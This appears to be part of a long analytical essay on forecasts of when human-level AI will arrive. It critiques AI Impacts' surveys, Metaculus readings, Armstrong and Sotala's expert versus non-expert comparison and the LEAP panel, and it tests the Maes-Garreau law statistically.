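The two dates for the 2022 survey, 2059 in Portfolio and 2060 in Grace and colleagues, probably differ because of rounding. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the result as 36.6 years, which is early 2059 when counted from the summer of 2022.

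The predicted wait for HLMI has clearly not stayed constant. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected date moved from 2061 to 2042, so the wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those 27 years are due to the passing of time, and the other 19 to the earlier expected date.

The gap shrank unevenly. Between 2016 and 2022 it fell by about eight years, while the predicted date hardly moved. Even that suggests some change of opinion, since six years without HLMI should by themselves have pushed the date later. The gap then shrank by 13 years in about fifteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and by another six years between October 2023 and December 2024.

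The largest drop, from 2022 to 2023, is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers, and found a *p*-value of 0.0001. The way the survey asks for dates affects the answers considerably, but even with the wording that produced the longer wait in 2023, the figure was 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

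Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which forecasters gave full automation an even chance moved 28 years later, so they put it further away in 2022 than they had in 2016. Over the same six years, the even-odds date for HLMI moved slightly earlier. Machines that can do every task (HLMI) should be able to do every job (full automation), so the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are so far apart. Since 2022, the full-automation date has moved 66 years earlier and the HLMI date about 18 years earlier.

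Thirty-two narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and their expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had also forecast in 2016, 15 had later dates by 2023 and three had earlier ones. Some of the later dates may have been unavoidable, because if researchers in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2020 and respondents in 2023 thought it still wasn't, the new date had to be later. The survey also kept all the old tasks, including any that its authors thought AI could already do, so respondents may have given future dates for things that had already happened.

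These surveys don't follow the same people over time. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey used six venues. The change probably had little effect, since Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues. The 2024 survey used the same six venues, and Portfolio reports that the survey team analysed 1,580 respondents. The team thought researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, the survey may understate how far expectations have moved.

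The analysts calculated the even-odds dates by fitting a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gave, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. The results aren't ordinary medians. Suppose three people give chances of 90, 45 and 45 per cent that HLMI will be feasible by 2040. The average is 60 per cent, so the combined curve passes even odds before 2040, although two of the three people think HLMI is less likely than not by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. A different method could change all the dates, which is a good reason to compare surveys only when the analysts have processed them in the same way.

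How much experts' dates seem to have changed depends on the survey used as the starting point. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, then roughly 27 to 38 years away. AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 dates, 2047 and 2042, are within the same range. The two projects surveyed different groups with different questions, so their results should not be joined into one series. If they were, experts would seem to have kept to about the same date for over a decade. It is safer to conclude that the time to AI has shrunk in both comparisons, and that the dramatic shift towards earlier dates is a finding about AI Impacts' series from 2016 onwards.

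The same survey question put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016, 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024. The last two results are within the 16-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala used in their 2012 count, but the 2016 result is well outside it. Only when the later two are taken alone do they seem to support the joke that experts always say "about twenty years".

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, updates its dates continually. In March 2026, ABC Money reported that the site's median forecast for "strong AGI" had moved later, to about November 2033. Metaculus's list of questions from 26 July 2026 gives October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which appears to be the same question. If so, the predicted wait fell from about seven years and eight months to just over six years in about four months.

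Two readings so close together can't test a pattern that supposedly lasts for decades, especially when one is second-hand. But they show that the median can rise or fall within months, so a longer series should use readings taken at regular intervals instead of memorable ones.

Comparisons over time would also have to use the same question throughout. The July list gives August 2028 for "weakly general AI", about four years before the date for the first general system. Both targets differ from HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Part of the 39-year drop from the 2016 survey's 45 years to Metaculus's six years in 2026 would therefore come from asking different people about a different kind of machine.

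## Comparing experts with non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala compared expert and non-expert predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, but their comparison is almost no evidence about expertise because they mistook the predictions labelled "expert authority" for a list of predictions by experts. They reported that 21 of the 62 predictions with that label (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and that charts of the two groups were almost identical.

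### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor predictions, which doesn't depend on the misread label. They summarized the psychological research on expert judgement in a table of contrasting conditions. The table below applies six of those conditions to human-level AI.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Predicting human-level AI |
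|---|---|---|
| they get feedback | they get none | nobody has yet seen a date confirmed |
| the task repeats | the task is unique | the first arrival happens only once |
| the problem breaks into parts | it doesn't | few predictors try, and the list of parts may be incomplete |
| experts agree on what they are judging | they disagree | dates fifty years apart are common |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare | there is no standard method |
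| people expect some errors | people expect few errors | people do expect errors |

Armstrong and Sotala considered only the last of these conditions clearly favourable, and thought feedback was among the most important. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the outcome within a day, and can check hundreds of forecasts a year. An AI researcher who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2020 had to wait thirty years to find out whether that one prediction was right.

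Experts can improve their predictions by dividing the problem into parts, practising on related tasks that do give feedback, or publishing interim predictions. Armstrong and Sotala credited Ray Kurzweil, Robin Hanson and David Waltz with using some of these approaches, but found that a surprisingly large number of predictors used none.

The theoretical case that experts' predictions are poor is convincing, but it is less helpful for comparing them with predictions by non-experts, who get no feedback either. AI researchers at least know what current systems can't do and how long earlier advances took, which might make their predictions slightly better. But people who work on a project tend to be bad at estimating when they will finish it. The psychological research doesn't show which effect is larger for AI.

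Armstrong and Sotala also argued that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions can't come from the training. Such disagreement persists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often differ greatly about timelines, even when they agree on definitions.

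Experts can disagree widely and still be worth consulting. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2040, and experts' predictions are spread evenly from 2020 to 2060 while non-experts' are spread evenly from 2050 to 2090. Predictions within each group differ by up to forty years, but the experts' average is exactly right and the non-experts' is thirty years too late.

### The misread column

The 2012 paper describes a sensible way to sort the predictions, separating those by journalists, writers and amateurs from those by people with expertise in fields such as AI research and software development. The spreadsheet Armstrong released has no column for this grouping.

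In her 2016 correction, Grace worked out which column they had used instead. Sixty-two predictions are labelled "expert authority" and the other 33 are not, which matches the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Grace found no other column that might have recorded expertise. Sotala agreed that this must have caused the error.

When a reader asked Grace how she had noticed the error, she said she didn't remember well but had used the data for many other purposes. She guessed that she had wanted to see how the expert comparison would change without the entries AI Impacts had deleted, and couldn't find the column she needed. The mistake was hard to spot from the paper alone because its text and totals are consistent with each other.

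The expert label depends on how someone argued on a particular occasion, so the five people with repeated entries, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appear in both groups. This overlap makes the groups more likely to look alike, although Grace calculated that the repeated entries make up only a little over 10 per cent of the data.

Grace found other people misclassified too, if an expert is someone who works or has worked in AI. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter and the roboticist Kevin Warwick were counted as non-experts, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were counted as experts. Without checking the data carefully, she estimated that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously dubious, and about 30 were dubious for other reasons.

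Mixing two groups in this way makes them look more alike. Suppose 30 per cent of experts and 50 per cent of non-experts predict AI 16 to 25 years ahead, a gap of 20 percentage points. If experts make up 90 per cent of the "expert authority" group and 40 per cent of the other, the shares in the two groups will be:

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 32 per cent

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42 per cent

The gap has halved. The 2012 figures can't be corrected this way because nobody has published the real proportions. Predictions that rest on expert judgement alone give similar dates to all the others.

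The original claim that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" still appears in the abstract of a copy of the 2012 paper on Open Philanthropy's website, with no correction above it. The claim is also in the 2014 journal article, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites as its source for the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

### What correct labels could have shown

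Even if every label had been right, 34 and 39 per cent would not have shown that experts and non-experts predict alike. The usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for a difference between two shares is:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

*p*₁ is 21/62, or 0.339, and *p*₂ is 13/33, or 0.394. The difference is −0.055 and the square root is 0.104, so the interval is −0.055 ± 0.204. The experts' share could plausibly be from 26 percentage points lower than the non-experts' to 15 points higher. The formula assumes that the 95 predictions are independent, but some people made several, so the real interval should be wider.

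A comparison this small can miss a large difference. If 20 per cent of experts and 40 per cent of non-experts really chose the range, samples of 62 and 33 would fail to show a significant difference nearly half the time. Narrowing the confidence interval to five percentage points either side would require about 700 independent predictions in each group, far more than anyone has collected.

Discussions of the 2012 result often treat three different claims as one. The weakest is that the comparison detected no difference. If the labels had been correct, that would have been a fair description of the figures, but the result depends as much on the small sample as on the experts.

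Comparing experts with non-experts over a single range of years can't establish the stronger claim that their predictions have the same distribution. For example, a third of each group might predict 16 to 25 years, while the remaining experts all predict less and the remaining non-experts all predict more. Armstrong and Sotala did compare whole charts, but 33 predictions spread over fifteen five-year bars average about two per bar, so a few people can change a chart's shape.

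The claim that the two groups are equally inaccurate is a separate one, because it depends on when AI arrives. Suppose an expert said "twenty years" in 1965 and a journalist said "twenty years" in 2012. The two predictions are identical on a chart of the time to AI, but if AI arrives in 2032, the journalist is exactly right and the expert is 47 years too early. Groups can also be equally inaccurate when their predictions differ. If AI arrives in 2040, a group that expected it in 2020 and a group that expected it in 2060 are both off by twenty years.

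Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that experts could still be more accurate despite the similar charts. They thought the similarity hinted strongly that both groups were using the same psychological procedures, which would make expertise useless here. A more ordinary explanation is that non-experts read what experts write. People who have seen the weather forecast give much the same chance of rain as the meteorologist, but this doesn't show that the meteorologist lacks expertise. If journalists in the 1960s took their dates from AI researchers, the two groups would match whether or not the researchers had any insight.

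### Four groups instead of two

The best available replacement comes from AI Impacts, which sorted the people in its edited dataset into artificial general intelligence researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. The dates below are median minPYs, with the number of predictions in brackets.

| Group | Predictions before 2000 | Predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | none | 2033 (13) |
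| Other AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |

Since 2000, AGI researchers have expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. For almost any date this century, the share of AGI researchers who expect it by then is at least 20 percentage points higher. Grace called this grouping the best proxy available for experts and non-experts, and thought the groups looked fairly different.

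The samples are very small, however. If the dates in each group roughly follow a bell curve with the 26-year standard deviation that Armstrong and colleagues found for the original collection, the 95 per cent interval for the 18-year gap runs from AGI researchers expecting AI 42 years earlier than the other group to expecting it 6 years later. The gap is probably real, but these data alone don't establish it.

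The medians for futurists and others are even less certain. With only six predictions, the median is halfway between the third and fourth, so the date of 2101 depends directly on two people's predictions. For six independent values, a standard confidence interval for the median, at about 97 per cent, runs from the earliest value to the latest.

Differences in when people made their predictions may also explain part of the gap. AI Impacts hadn't checked for this among the predictions made since 2000. If these run from 2000 to 2015, this difference in timing could account for at most about fifteen years of the gap, and only if every AGI researcher made their predictions at the start of the period and every other AI researcher at the end.

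Differences in when people made their predictions matter more for predictions from before 2000. In that period, about 70 per cent of the AI researchers gave earlier dates for human-level AI than any of the futurists did. AI Impacts attributes at least part of this to the researchers having written much earlier, so their median of 1988 is poor evidence that they were more optimistic than the futurists.

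AI Impacts sorted people "as best we could" by their apparent research areas and activities, and called the categories ambiguous. Kurzweil, for example, could be classed as an AI researcher or a futurist. Whoever sorts the people may also be more inclined to call someone a futurist if they know that person expects AI soon, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Sorting people from their CVs, without seeing their predicted dates, would prevent this.

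Grace's correction includes a new analysis by Armstrong, meant as a possible replacement for the charts in the 2012 paper. He used the same four groups and counted the time to AI from the year of each prediction, which removes most of the timing problem.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
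| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse", but read them as showing that AGI researchers are optimistic, futurists are fairly similar to them, and the others are pessimistic. This differs from the result in the 2012 abstract. He also replied that every group except "other" still clearly favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead when predicting AI.

That reply supports the cluster rather than the claim about experts, and it is stronger for some groups than for others. The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 predictions by AGI researchers falling in the favoured range, 7 of 15 by futurists, 6 of 22 by other AI researchers and 1 of 8 by everyone else. About five of the other AI researchers' predictions are more than 75 years ahead, nearly as many as fall in the range, so this group hardly shows a clear preference for it. The range has also changed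 again, from 16 to 25 years to a wider one that starts at 10.

The comparison also depends heavily on who counts as an expert. If experts are all the AI researchers, including those working on AGI, 13 of their 35 predictions (37 per cent) are in the range, compared with 8 of 23 (35 per cent) for everyone else. The two groups look alike, much as they did in 2012. But if futurists also count as experts because they have thought about the question for longest, the shares become 20 of 50 (40 per cent) for experts and 1 of 8 (13 per cent) for non-experts. The shares are close under the first definition because it groups optimistic AGI researchers with more cautious colleagues, and optimistic futurists with more cautious outsiders.

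### Knowledge or self-selection

If AGI researchers do expect human-level AI sooner, one explanation is that they know more about it. They have studied how to build a general system, while most AI researchers work on narrower problems, such as recognising tumours in medical images. Researchers who specialise in a narrow problem may know little about what a general system requires, and so may give a late date.

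The other explanation is that people choose the field because they are optimistic. A student who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on it. This can produce a large gap between experts and non-experts even if working in the field teaches people nothing about when human-level AI will arrive.

AGI researchers could expect human-level AI sooner than other researchers do simply because people who already expect it soon are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 young researchers expect AI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, with 100 people giving each answer. If 20 per cent of those who expect it within 30 years go into AGI research, and 5 per cent of the rest do, the field gains 60 people from the first group and 35 from the second. Even if nobody changes their mind, the median expectation will be 30 years among the AGI researchers and 60 years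 among the 905 people who work elsewhere.

Self-selection makes the AGI researchers' agreement with each other weak evidence, since the field attracted people who already agreed. They could still be right, because some may have been optimistic for good reasons as students and chosen their careers accordingly. Self-selection could also bias the other AI researchers towards late dates, because the people who expected AI soonest have left that group.

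If the gap exists because researchers learn something that makes AI look closer, their predicted dates should move earlier after they enter the field, and by more than those of similar people elsewhere. If selection explains it, the gap should already exist among new doctoral students. The edited dataset can't distinguish these two explanations because it has only one prediction from most people.

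Outside this dataset, researchers have also expected AGI specialists to be unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), which reports Toby Walsh's survey, criticises the sample in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey on these grounds. Only 29 of its 170 respondents came from the group of leading experts, the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Walsh set out to survey many more AI and robotics researchers, conjecturing that those not focused on AGI would be more cautious. However, a gap in that direction would fit either explanation.

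### Choosing the groups before asking

The cleanest way to compare experts with non-experts is to define the groups first and then ask both the same question. Walsh did this in 2017, asking when a computer might be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The experts included authors from major AI and robotics conferences, and the non-experts were online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players.

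The non-experts expected such machines much sooner than the experts did, with a median date of 2039 according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The gap was about half a century for the year by which respondents were 90 per cent confident. In the edited dataset, by contrast, people outside AI and futurism gave the latest dates. The non-experts had just read that a computer could beat poker professionals and may have been unusually impressed with AI, so they are a poor guide to what the public thought.

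The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) compares more carefully chosen groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Superforecasters are a separate group. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a large forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest by doing very well on a public forecasting site. The panel also includes members of the public, most of whom had taken part in earlier research. The researchers reweight the public's answers to match the US population.

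These definitions avoid several problems with the 2012 comparison. Nobody has to infer a person's expertise from a sentence about AI, a person can't be an expert on one day and a non-expert on the next, and everyone answers in the same period. The institute also asks the same people again later, so it can tell whether predictions changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

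In the 2025 results, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while the median member of the public said 50 per cent. The median expert also expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10 per cent for the public. Both differences are statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

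The groups still overlap a great deal. Across the questions with a clear link to AI progress, a randomly chosen expert was 16 per cent more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert would predict faster progress in about 58% of such pairs. A large sample can therefore establish that experts and the public differ, even though knowing which group someone belongs to is little help in guessing their prediction. The 2012 comparison used such a small sample that it could have missed a far bigger difference.

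Murphy and colleagues also compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and found only small differences that were rarely significant. The panel's categories don't separate people who work on AGI from other computer scientists, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with AI Impacts' 18-year gap. The experts disagreed widely with each other. On questions that let them express their uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49 per cent.

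The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers, given in April and May 2026, to a question about AGI itself. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in each mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. This definition is far more precise than those behind the older predictions, and more demanding than most of them.

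The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

The median expert's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median chance of that is 80 per cent, so a 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 if it does becomes an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, which is less than even. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent, halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This date is approximate, because the medians for the separate questions may come from different people, but it is fairer than 2050 to compare with the minimum probable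 years in the older data.

The groups differed more on a question about shorter-term progress. They predicted when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median years were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were much closer, with models expected to manage tasks of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively at the same success rate.

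In 2025 superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, but in 2026 they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. The questions differed between the two years, but the institute repeated one, which asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered it both times, the average rating rose over nine months by 0.39 levels for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

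Across the three collections, the supposed views of non-experts depend heavily on who represents them.

| Collection | Who the non-experts were | Compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' edited dataset, since 2000 | six predictions from outside AI and futurism | later dates |
| Walsh's survey, 2017 | readers of an article about a poker program | much earlier dates |
| LEAP, 2025 and 2026 | a weighted sample of the US public | slower progress on most questions |

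Researchers who sample carefully can still misdescribe the answers. The 2025 paper reports that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The experts were asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario as the best match in 2030. An expert could be certain that 23 per cent will choose "rapid" and still think it has no chance of being the most popular choice. Readers objected, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising both the report and the post. As with the 2012 spreadsheet, people recorded the answers correctly but misdescribed what they measured.

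The panel's forecasts can also be compared for accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd is a member of the panel and was also scoring his own forecasts, so he had an interest in the result. The outcomes were mostly test scores, company revenue and the use of AI at work, over a period of unusually fast progress that favoured people who were optimistic about AI. These results are some evidence that experts forecast better over months, where feedback exists, but they can't show whether the same people are better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

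## Testing whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

The idea behind the Maes-Garreau law is that people who hope advanced machines will save them from dying may predict an earlier arrival, because machines that came after their death would be too late to help them. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the original dataset and rejected it. They were probably right, but they never worked out what the data would look like if predictions were unrelated to the predictors' own deaths.

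### From a talk to a law

In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had supervised her postdoctoral work, described the talk about a decade later in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). According to Brooks, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that human consciousness would be downloaded into computers, and compared the dates they predicted with the years they would turn seventy. He wrote that the years matched for every one of them.

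Nobody can check Maes's finding, because she neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The 1993 Ars Electronica festival catalogue lists a text by her called "Building Artificial Creatures", which sounds like a different subject. Brooks doesn't say how many people she found or how close the two dates had to be to count as a match.

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalized the story into a law in a 2007 essay, *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He explained that Maes's colleagues cared about the date because they thought anyone still alive at the Singularity, when the first superhuman AI arrives, could live on indefinitely. They believed people could persuade this AI to develop downloading immediately. Kelly and a researcher collected all the predictions of the Singularity they could find and looked up when the predictors were born. In half the cases, the predictor would still be alive on the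 predicted date, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

Joel Garreau, a journalist who had written about these beliefs in his book *Radical Evolution*, thought that people also predict other plausible technologies will arrive within their own lifetimes. Kelly combined the two observations and proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before the Maes-Garreau point, which he defined as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is alive.

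Kelly's own evidence supports this only weakly, because half is not most and few people live to 100. He also thought it significant that several upheavals, including China's economy overtaking America's, were predicted for 2040, which he gave as the baby boomers' Maes-Garreau point. But he described the boomers as born about 1950 with a lifespan of about 80 years, which gives 2030, and coincidences are easy to find if a match can be ten years off. Kelly acknowledged that he hadn't researched other kinds of prediction to confirm the general law.

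### Before death, or just before it

The weak form of the claim, Kelly's law, is that people predict the technology will arrive before they die. The strong form, Maes's finding as Brooks tells it, is that they predict it will arrive just before they die. If a 40-year-old in 2010 expects to live until 2050, a prediction of 2020 fits only the weak form, while a prediction of 2048 fits both.

The same result can support one form of the law and contradict the other. When Armstrong first published *AI timeline predictions*, he believed that the database contained no ages. He guessed that most predictors weren't in their fifties or sixties, inferred that most of them expected AI some time before they died, and concluded that the results seemed to contradict the law. They would have contradicted only the strong form, because under Kelly's wording most predictors should expect AI before they die.

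The ages were in a file that Armstrong hadn't been looking at. Sotala pointed this out in the comments and ran the test himself.

### Sotala's counts

Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80. He found 65 predictions for which he knew the predictor's age or could tell that the predictor would be dead by the predicted date. Of these, 31 (48 per cent) placed AI's arrival within the predictor's lifetime. When he kept only the earliest prediction from each person, the count was 19 of 46 (41 per cent).

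Both shares are below half, so the weak form seems to fail. But Sotala's way of choosing the predictions pushed the shares down, because people of unknown age could only count against the law. If two such people predicted AI in 2030 and 2200, he could include only the second, who would obviously be dead by then.

A reader asked how many predictions fell close to the end of the predictor's expected lifetime, since the law was mainly about those. Sotala then subtracted each person's expected year of death from their predicted date for AI. For example, Alan Turing was born in 1912, so an assumed lifespan of 80 years puts his expected death in 1992. He predicted AI for 2000, which gives a difference of +8, or eight years after his expected death. A negative difference means that the person predicted AI within their own expected lifetime.

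Sotala published 37 of these differences, one per person, in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*. He had counted 46 people, but presumably didn't know the ages of the other nine. Armstrong added to the post that only six of the 37 differences (16 per cent) fell within five years of the person's expected death, in either direction. In their later paper, Armstrong and Sotala used 55 predictions, found 12 (22 per cent) within the same limits, and concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

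The paper doesn't explain why the number rose from 37 to 55. The most likely reason is that it includes repeated statements by the same person, since the increase of 18 is close to the number of repeats, 19, that Sotala had removed from his first count. If so, six of the 18 additional statements fall close to the predictor's death, and those six could come from just two or three people.

### The 37 differences

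Sotala thought the 37 values looked "pretty evenly distributed". Grouping them into eleven-year periods, the width of Armstrong's window, shows more detail.

| When AI arrives, relative to the predictor's expected death | People |
|---|---|
| 39 to 49 years before | 3 |
| 28 to 38 years before | 1 |
| 17 to 27 years before | 4 |
| 6 to 16 years before | 7 |
| within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 16 years after | 4 |
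| 17 to 27 years after | 2 |
| 28 to 38 years after | 2 |
| 39 to 49 years after | 0 |
| 50 to 60 years after | 4 |
| more than 60 years after | 4 |

The median difference is +2 years. A median near zero shows only that about as many people expected AI before their deaths as after, so it gives the strong form little support. If half of a group expected AI 40 years before they died and the other half 40 years after, the median would be zero even though nobody's date was near their death.

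Predicted arrival dates vary widely relative to the predictors' deaths. The standard deviation is about 45 years, or about 35 without one person who expected AI 184 years after their death. The middle half of the predictions range from 10 years before the predictor's death to 30 years after it. This spread suggests that people were not timing their predictions so that AI would arrive soon enough to save them.

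There is no peak at death either. The window centred on death holds six people, the one before it seven and the one after it four. Since the law refers to predictions "just before death", a window that ends at death is arguably a fairer test. The eleven years ending in the year of death hold nine people (24 per cent), more than any other eleven-year window. But that lead is partly a result of comparing many possible windows, and moving two or three people would remove it. The values form a broad hump around the time of death, with a long tail of later dates.

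### How many would match by chance

One would also expect a broad hump if people paid no attention to their own deaths. Many predictors are middle-aged, with about 30 years left to live on Sotala's assumption, and many predict AI a few decades ahead, so some of the predicted dates are bound to fall near the predictor's death. The popularity of predictions of about twenty years has the same effect, since a 60-year-old who makes one is predicting AI around the year they turn 80.

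One reader of the post proposed the right comparison, which is to pair ages with predictions at random. The researcher shuffles the real times to AI among the real ages, then counts how many of the resulting dates fall within five years of death. Repeating this thousands of times shows what counts to expect if age and prediction are unrelated. The real count supports the law only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

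Suppose three people have 50, 30 and 10 years left to live, and they predict AI in 45, 25 and 15 years respectively. Each predicted date is within five years of the predictor's death. Shuffling the predictions at random among them gives each person a one in three chance of getting a date that close to their own death, so on average one of the three will match. The real count of three is well above that, but with so few people, one shuffle in six would still match all three.

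Neither the post nor the paper reports such a shuffle, but a rough calculation can stand in for it. This assumes that the predictors' average age is 50, with a standard deviation of 15 years, that everyone lives to 80, and that the times to AI follow the same lognormal curve as in the earlier check on the cluster around twenty years. If age and prediction are unrelated, about 16 per cent of the predicted dates will fall within five years of the predictor's death, and about 53 per cent will fall before the predictor's death.

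Of Sotala's 37 values, 16 per cent fall within five years of death, and 49 per cent fall in or before the year of death. The calculation fits these figures better than its rough assumptions would lead one to expect, and the Maes-Garreau law is not needed to explain them. The paper's 22 per cent is a little higher than the calculation suggests, but chance would produce 12 or more matches among 55 independent predictions about one time in seven, and more often if the 55 include several predictions by the same people.

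Armstrong and Sotala treated 22 per cent as obviously too low for the law to be true. It is too low if the law is supposed to apply to everyone, but their test can't rule out that it applies to a minority. If one predictor in ten dated AI by their own death and the others ignored it, about 24 per cent of the dates would fall within five years of death. A sample of 37 people, or even 55, is too small to distinguish that reliably from chance.

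Another of Sotala's results counts against the strong form. He plotted the differences against age and found that younger people were more likely to expect AI within their lifetimes. This would be expected if the predicted time to AI did not depend on age, because a 30-year-old has more years left to live. If everyone predicted AI just before their own death, the young and the old would be equally likely to expect it within their lifetimes.

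### How long people live

Maes assumed a lifespan of 70 years, Sotala 80 and Kelly 100. For someone born in 1950, those lifespans end in 2020, 2030 and 2050, so the choice can easily determine whether a predicted date falls within the predictor's lifetime. Readers can check the effect using Sotala's values, because raising the assumed lifespan by five years lowers each difference between the predicted date and the expected year of death by five years, except for people already over 80, whom he treated separately.

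| Assumed lifespan | Within five years of death | In or before the year of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8 of 37 (22%) | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| 75 | 9 of 37 (24%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| 80 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| 85 | 7 of 37 (19%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 90 | 3 of 37 (8%) | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| 100 | 3 of 37 (8%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |

The strong form does poorly at every assumed lifespan. On the same predictions, the weak form fails with an assumed lifespan of 70 years and passes comfortably with one of 100. A claim that "most" people expect AI in their lifetimes therefore means little unless it states the assumed lifespan and compares the result with the share expected by chance, which also rises with lifespan.

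Assuming the same lifespan for everyone is also unrealistic, since a 79-year-old can usually expect to live several more years, not one. Sotala's first method assumed death at 80, which failed for people who made predictions after that age, so he set their expected death at their current age. He called this "somewhat ugly" and said the alternative was to look up actuarial statistics for each age and year. Those statistics would give older predictors more time and so move some of their predicted dates from after their expected death to before it.

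The law is about people's hopes, so a test of it should use the lifespan each person expects, which actuarial tables can't provide. Someone born in 1960 who believes that medicine will soon extend life by decades may be confident of living to 2070, while a researcher who assumes an 80-year lifespan would count that date as thirty years too late.

### The correlation between age and time to AI

AI Impacts used its edited dataset to test the Maes-Garreau law without choosing a lifespan. It found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between the predictors' ages and the predicted time to AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses this result as its main evidence that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

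To see why the correlation is relevant, let *A* be a person's age, *T* the predicted time to AI and *L* the lifespan. If everyone placed AI exactly at their own death, then

*T* = *L* − *A*

If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, and everyone had the same lifespan, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted time to AI by one year. The correlation between age and predicted time would then be −1, whatever the lifespan was.

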